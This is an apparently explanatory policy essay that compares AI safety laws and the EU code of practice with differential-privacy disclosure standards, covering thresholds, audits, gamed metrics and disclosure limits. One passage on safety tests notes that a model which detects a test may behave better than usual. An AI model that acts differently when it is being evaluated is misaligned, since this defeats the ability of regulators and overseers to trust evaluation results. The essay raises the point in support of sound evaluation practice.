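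New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

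The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels based on what its models can do, and at least one level must be higher than the model has yet reached.

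| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act |
| Who sets capability thresholds? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within common rules |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Not compared here | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
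| Independent checks | No required audit | No required audit | Annual audits from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

None of the four sets a common capability threshold, so Anthropic could keep its threshold of doubled progress, OpenAI could keep its comparison with 2024, and both could comply. AI that speeds up AI research isn't one of the EU's four named risks, though it is relevant to one of them, loss of control.

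Without a common threshold, an independent auditor has to measure a company mainly against its own framework. The auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the right people saw the results, and whether the protections were in place before a release. This would help because outsiders currently have to trust the company on all three. But two companies could pass with very different thresholds, just as two correct DP proofs can protect different units.

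Such laws may also reward vagueness. An auditor can prove that a company broke a promise to act when research progress doubles, but it is much harder to prove that one broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards". The EU's requirement that risk levels be measurable partly addresses this by limiting how vague a threshold can be, without dictating where to set it.

Management certificates have the same limit as audits. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A certified company can have excellent procedures for applying a threshold that its competitors would consider much too high.

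The existing instruments therefore do different jobs:

| Instrument | Vocabulary | Disclosure | Measurement | Acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guidelines | Yes | Recommended | Advice on δ and conversions | Rule of thumb only |
| Proposed DP label | Partly | Yes, if developers adopt it | No | No |
| DP deployment registry | Yes | Voluntary, in three tiers | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 20889 | Yes | No | No | No |
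| Commerce order | Defines three methods | No | No | No, but bans one method |
| State AI laws | Define key terms | Yes | No common test | No common threshold |
| EU code | Names four risks | Yes, mostly to the regulator | General rules for evaluations | Developers set it under common rules |

The last two columns have the fewest entries. Vocabulary and disclosure are easier to agree on because companies can do so without changing their own products or admitting that a rival's product is safer.

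### Would one definition suit all data?

One objection to stricter standards is that no single definition suits every kind of data. A law that required person-level guarantees for all AI training might be impossible to follow for web pages that don't identify their authors. It might also encourage developers to guess who wrote each page, which would itself be a privacy problem.

Safety definitions also become outdated. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly revised its AI research threshold. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could become outdated too, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

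One answer is to standardise what developers report and let them choose the definition. A developer could choose the privacy unit that fits its data, explain the choice, and also give the result for a few common cases. Google, for example, could publish VaultGemma's ε for someone whose text fills one, ten or 100 sequences. Google wouldn't need to know who wrote each text, and readers could look up the case closest to their own. NIST's default of user-level privacy could work similarly if developers who departed from it had to say so and explain why.

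This reply works less well for safety thresholds. No formula converts Anthropic's threshold into OpenAI's, so each company would have to do the extra work of assessing its models against a common definition as well as its own. The common definition would also need regular revision. But it could at first cover only one narrow subject, such as help with known biological weapons, where the companies' thresholds are already fairly similar.

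### Would companies game a headline number?

Experts in the label study worried about giving a single number too much attention. One said people would compare numbers because it is easy, and might draw the wrong conclusions. Another complained that discussions had become only "about epsilon".

A developer can report a lower ε without adding noise by choosing a smaller unit, using add-or-remove where substitution would be more relevant, raising δ, or reporting the loss per day instead of the total. A standard that set only a maximum ε would encourage all of these. If a simple grading system required ε ≤ 1 for an A, a developer at 1.05 would gain more from a slightly different calculation than one at 3 would gain from a real improvement.

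Developers can already do all this, but a good standard would remove some of the options. If it fixed the unit, the neighbouring rule and δ, developers could honestly lower ε mainly by adding noise, limiting each person's data or finding a better proof. A better proof would lower the published number without changing the model, but it would give readers a more accurate limit. The two proposals for a common privacy scale would also reduce the dependence on δ.

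Safety tests are harder to protect, because a developer can train a model on the test or on very similar material. Even a partly secret test such as AILuminate can become outdated, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Regulators would therefore be wise to use several tests and replace them often.

### Could disclosure reveal too much?

Companies may also refuse to publish details that competitors or attackers could use. The security argument is weak for DP itself because the guarantee already assumes a well-informed attacker. Publishing ε, δ and the unit shouldn't weaken that guarantee. If an organisation has to keep its mechanism secret to protect people, it is relying on something other than DP.

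Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern, because outsiders need the batch size, number of steps and sampling rate to recalculate a guarantee, and those numbers reveal something about how a company trains its models. Google published them for VaultGemma, a small research model, but it might hesitate to do so for a leading one. A developer could instead publish a μ or a full trade-off curve, so that readers could compare the guarantee without seeing the training settings. Readers would then have to trust the calculation, or an auditor who had checked it.

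Disclosure can also affect whether people provide data. One expert in the label study thought that people in very small groups might not answer a survey if its label showed that the results for their group would be useless. Hiding this from them would be an odd solution, because they would then give up some privacy for little benefit.

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could help the next person. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment might instead have helped competitors. SB 53 allows companies to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow.

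The EU code relies more on confidential disclosure. Companies send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary. A regulator that receives full reports from several companies could compare them even if the public can't. The public would still need to know which definition the regulator applied, but the regulator could publish that without revealing any company's secrets.
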